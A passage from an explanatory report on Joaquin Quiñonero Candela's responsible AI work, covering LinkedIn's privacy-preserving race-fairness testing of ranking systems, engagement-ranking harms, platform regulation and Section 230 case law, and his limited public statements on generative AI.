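P(race | surname, location) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(location | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system computes the right-hand side for each of six categories, then scales the results to add up to 1. In a mock example from the 2024 paper, a person called Diaz in one postcode has an 81 percent probability of being Hispanic and a 13 percent probability of being white. That person counts as 0.81 of a member in the Hispanic average and 0.13 in the white average.

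Encryption lets the two teams combine their data without showing it to each other:

1. The responsible AI team randomly changes about 5 percent of the Self-ID answers, so that nobody can be sure a particular answer is genuine, and combines them with the estimates.
2. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own secret key. The order of the keys makes no difference to the result, so the teams can match their records without revealing the IDs.
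3. The product team encrypts its test values, which it derives from scores and outcomes, in a form that still allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The responsible AI team weights them by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
4. The product team decrypts only the results for each group.

The system then deletes the data on individuals, and members can opt out of the measurement altogether.

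Osoba and colleagues give results for two ranking systems. One ranks members, and the researchers tested it by comparing neighbours in its lists. If members of one group regularly prove better matches than the people ranked just above them, the system is ranking that group too low. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign that either group was ranked too low in the top six places.

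The other system recommends items, apparently jobs, and the researchers tested whether it ranked them equally well for viewers in all six categories. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. But every group's ranking quality was below 80 percent of the figure for the full test data, which should not happen if the people in the test are typical users. The researchers think the most likely cause is that they had to exclude members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws.

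These results are encouraging but weaker than they seem, because uncertain estimates of race make real gaps look smaller. Suppose group A succeeds 10 percent of the time and group B 14 percent. Half of all members have names and locations that suggest a 70 percent chance of belonging to A, and the other half a 70 percent chance of belonging to B. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, averages weighted by them are 11.7 percent for A and 12.3 percent for B, so a gap of 4 points shrinks to about 0.6. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this dilution, and also that their confidence intervals do not account for errors in the race estimates. The absence of a significant gap could mean that the systems are fair or that the measurement is too imprecise to detect a gap.

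### What survived from the 2023 framework

LinkedIn still follows the framework's central idea of comparing how people fare with how the model ranked them, rather than simply counting how many from each group appear. It also keeps separate tests for the people in a ranking and the people viewing it. According to Social Media Today, Jain described the same two checks for the feed in 2025. One tests whether any group is systematically ranked lower, and the other tests whether any group sees a worse feed.

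The tests have changed since 2023. The one closest to the 2023 version compares outcomes at the same score, but according to the 2026 paper, LinkedIn had not yet deployed that design for race. LinkedIn has also added a measure of how often a model wrongly flags people in each group, which is closer to Google's approach than the 2023 default was.

The largest difference is in what LinkedIn can do when it finds a bias. Badrinarayanan and colleagues rule out using the race estimates to change how a system treats an individual member, and the estimates are deleted after each test. A correction like the one in People Also Viewed would need an estimate for every member at the moment of scoring, so LinkedIn will have to fix any racial gap without using members' race at that point. In People Also Viewed, the best fix that did not adjust scores by gender removed only a fifth of the gender gap.

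## What did he say about governing recommendation systems and generative AI?

LinkedIn wrote the fairness framework for itself. Quiñonero Candela's main publication from these years on how governments and other outsiders should govern recommendation systems is the 2022 Harvard primer on social media recommendation algorithms. He and his four co-authors call for a combination of government regulation, self-governance and external oversight. He also discussed responsible AI on two podcasts in 2022. He said very little publicly about generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

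### How ranking for engagement can cause harm

In 2021, 81 percent of American adults said they used YouTube and 69 percent said they used Facebook, according to the Belfer Center primer. About half of Americans got news from social media at least sometimes. Social media feeds rank posts by how likely each user is to view, click, like or share them. Companies say this connects people with what matters to them. Critics say this ranking favours whatever keeps people on the site, even if the content is harmful or of poor quality.

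This can happen without anyone intending it. A hypothetical platform scores each post by adding the probabilities that a user will like, comment on and share it, counting a comment as five likes and a share as ten. A friend's holiday photo has a 10 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a comment and 1 percent of a share, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30. A false health rumour has a 6 percent chance of a like, 8 percent of a comment and 4 percent of a share, so it scores 0.06 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.86 and ranks above the photo. Comments objecting to the rumour would also count towards its score.

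One remedy is to rank posts for other values, such as well-being or factual accuracy. For example, a platform could use software to estimate the chance that each post is false, and subtract 0.9 times that chance from the post's score. The five authors warn that ranking for such values is difficult and usually brings trade-offs and unforeseen consequences.

| Post | Engagement score | Estimated chance it is false | Score after penalty |
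|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 |
| False health rumour | 0.86 | 70% | 0.23 |
| Accurate report on a disputed subject | 0.60 | 50% | 0.15 |

The rumour drops below the photo, but the accurate report drops to last place because the software misclassified it. Changing the size of the penalty would not help, because any penalty large enough to put the rumour below the photo also puts the report below it.

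### Which laws might work

The primer groups the options into legislation, self-regulation and external oversight. It reports that some legal scholars and commentators consider privacy and antitrust laws more feasible than laws making platforms liable for content they host or amplify. A liability law has to favour some content over other content, and American courts might strike it down for violating the constitutional right to free speech. Privacy and antitrust laws avoid that problem, and would give users more control over their data and more ranking algorithms to choose from.

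The antitrust proposal, algorithmic interoperability, would require a large platform to let other companies' software rank its posts. In the health rumour example, a user could keep the engagement ranking or switch to a rival's version that penalises likely falsehoods, and no official would have to rule on the rumour.

But choice doesn't help the many users who never change a default setting, and somebody who enjoys rumours can keep the feed that supplies them, whatever the effect on other people. Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher, argued for a more direct approach in April 2022 on Podcast Partners' *In Reality*, a podcast about misinformation. He said that engineers optimise for a measurable result without regard to its social effects, and that regulation should therefore weigh a technology's social harms against its effectiveness, much as stop signs slow traffic for the sake of safety.

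The law on liability has changed since the primer came out. One obstacle to liability was Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* found that platforms had so far used it successfully in cases about recommendations. But some federal judges were uneasy about applying it to a technology much less common in 1996.

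In 2024 the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the free-speech challenge, but the majority also wrote that a platform's choices about what to display can be protected speech. Weeks later, in Anderson v. TikTok, a federal appeals court used that reasoning to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230, which covers other people's speech, did not protect them.

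Huddleston warns in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* that this could create a new "moderator's dilemma", in which organising content exposes a platform to lawsuits and leaving it alone makes the service worse. The Supreme Court's ruling strengthened the constitutional objection that the primer reports, but the appeals court's ruling weakened platforms' protection under Section 230.

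The primer itself calls for a combination of regulation, self-governance and external oversight. It attributes the view about feasibility to other people, so none of this shows which law Quiñonero Candela preferred.

### Giving outsiders the data

The five authors also want external researchers and regulators to have more data on how platforms' algorithms work and what results they produce, arguing that lasting solutions depend on understanding both better. The outside researchers who audited LinkedIn's recruiter search, for example, lacked data on candidates' gender and had to guess it from first names. Quiñonero Candela backed this recommendation while working for LinkedIn, even though such rules could have applied to the company.

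The Knight-Georgetown Institute's later proposal, *Better Feeds*, is more specific about what platforms should reveal. It would require them to publish the data and weights used in their recommendations, and the measures they use to assess long-term value to users and to judge the teams in charge. In the example, the public would learn that a share counts as much as ten likes, and whether managers reward the team for raising engagement. The weights alone would not show how many people saw the health rumour, so researchers also need data on outcomes, which the primer calls for as well.

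Data access and interoperability can both involve giving personal data to outsiders, which has gone badly before. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that a university researcher had built. Researchers can often work with results for groups, as LinkedIn's product teams do when they test for bias, but a company that ranks posts for individual users needs more data about each of them.

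### From optimism to doubt

The Cambridge Analytica scandal was also a turning point for Quiñonero Candela, according to Podcast Partners' notes for his episode of *In Reality*. Podcast Partners published the notes on 19 April 2022, about two months after he joined LinkedIn.

According to the notes, he was initially optimistic about social media. The Arab Spring of 2011, when protesters used it to organise, had special meaning for him as a native of Morocco. After the 2016 American election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, he realised that people could misuse the tools he had helped create. He turned to AI ethics at Facebook, and the notes present his work at LinkedIn as continuing that mission.

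The producers wrote this account and may have made his change of views seem neater than it was. The episode's title, "From optimism to doubt (and back)", implies that he had regained some of his optimism, but the notes give no reason.

An earlier article, *He got Facebook hooked on AI* (Hao, 2021), supports the timing. It begins with him apologising to a conference audience on 23 March 2018, days after the scandal broke. He started Facebook's Society and AI Lab the following month. But the conference had already booked him to speak about AI, ethics and privacy, so his interest in these topics was not purely a reaction to the scandal.

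### Is responsible AI good for business?

The second podcast was an In AI We Trust? interview, which the podcast directory PodM8 dates to 7 December 2022. The episode's title is a question, whether companies can meet business goals and attain responsible AI, followed by the answer "we can and must". That wording is the show's, but it fits a view he has expressed throughout his career, including at Facebook, where he said responsible AI was "no zero-sum game".

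The EqualAI notes list the topics as AI storytelling, ethics by design, the need for diversity in building effective AI, and his strategies for making responsible AI a priority for engineers and policy-makers. "Ethics by design" usually means considering ethical problems while building a product, not after launch. The notes do not record his arguments.

The gender correction in People Also Viewed supports the claim, since it also raised profile actions by 2 percent. But the harm in that case came from a mistake, so more accurate scores helped both women and the company.

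The health rumour is a harder case because the model correctly predicts that people are more likely to comment on it and share it. A more accurate model would put it at the top more reliably, so the company has to give up some engagement to push it down. The company might still gain in the long run if users stay longer on a site they trust, but that benefit is slower to appear and harder to measure than a click. Responsible AI therefore fits business goals better when harm comes from the model's errors than when it comes from the goal the model is optimised for.

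Karen Hao investigated Facebook's responsible AI team for nine months. MIT Technology Review published her article in March 2021, while Quiñonero Candela was still the company's technical lead for responsible AI. The following month, she told an Earwolf (2021) podcast that she had assumed the team must be working on the algorithms that critics complained about, then realised that the story was "actually about what it doesn't do". She argued that the team had concentrated on bias, and that Facebook's pursuit of growth stood in the way of dealing with misinformation and polarisation.

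Her criticism weakens the success at LinkedIn as evidence that responsible AI and business goals are compatible, though the work on bias still has some value. A company is more likely to pay for responsible AI work, and to publish the results, when it also helps the business. If so, the published cases will make the two goals look more compatible than they are.

Quiñonero Candela gave a much warmer account of the team when he left Facebook later in 2021. According to The Org, he thanked the company's AI leadership for its support in his farewell post and wrote that responsible AI was "now one of the core groups in the AI org". He did not present the post as a reply to Hao. The two accounts could both be true, because a team can have high standing among a company's AI staff without the power to change what its main product is optimised for.

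He and Hao both became non-resident fellows of the same Harvard project in 2021, according to the Belfer Center (2021) annual report. They later held a live public conversation there called "Finding Solutions: Choice, Control, and Content Policies". It took place before the December 2022 podcast, whose notes list it. The title suggests they discussed users' control over their feeds, which the primer also covers, but it does not show whether he answered her criticism of Facebook.

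### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before that podcast came out, so more than half of Quiñonero Candela's time at LinkedIn fell after the start of the generative AI boom. The public record of those months contains no substantial talk, post or interview by him on generative AI. The closest he came was a brief point in the fairness paper he co-wrote, that generative models need other definitions of fairness, suited to the context.

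Predictive parity requires scores and outcomes to compare. A generative tool that drafts a member's profile summary produces a paragraph instead of a score, and there may be no single outcome to check it against. Each fairness test for such tools needs its own definition of a good result. One test might check whether the tool describes women's achievements more timidly than men's. For a tool that answers career questions, a test might check whether people who write in imperfect English get equally useful advice.

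In 2023, LinkedIn published five responsible AI principles that apply to AI in general. They commit the company to advancing economic opportunity, upholding trust, promoting fairness and inclusion, providing transparency and embracing accountability. The principles are company policy and aren't evidence of Quiñonero Candela's own views on generative AI. They are also much less specific than the fairness framework, which gives engineers a test that a model can fail.
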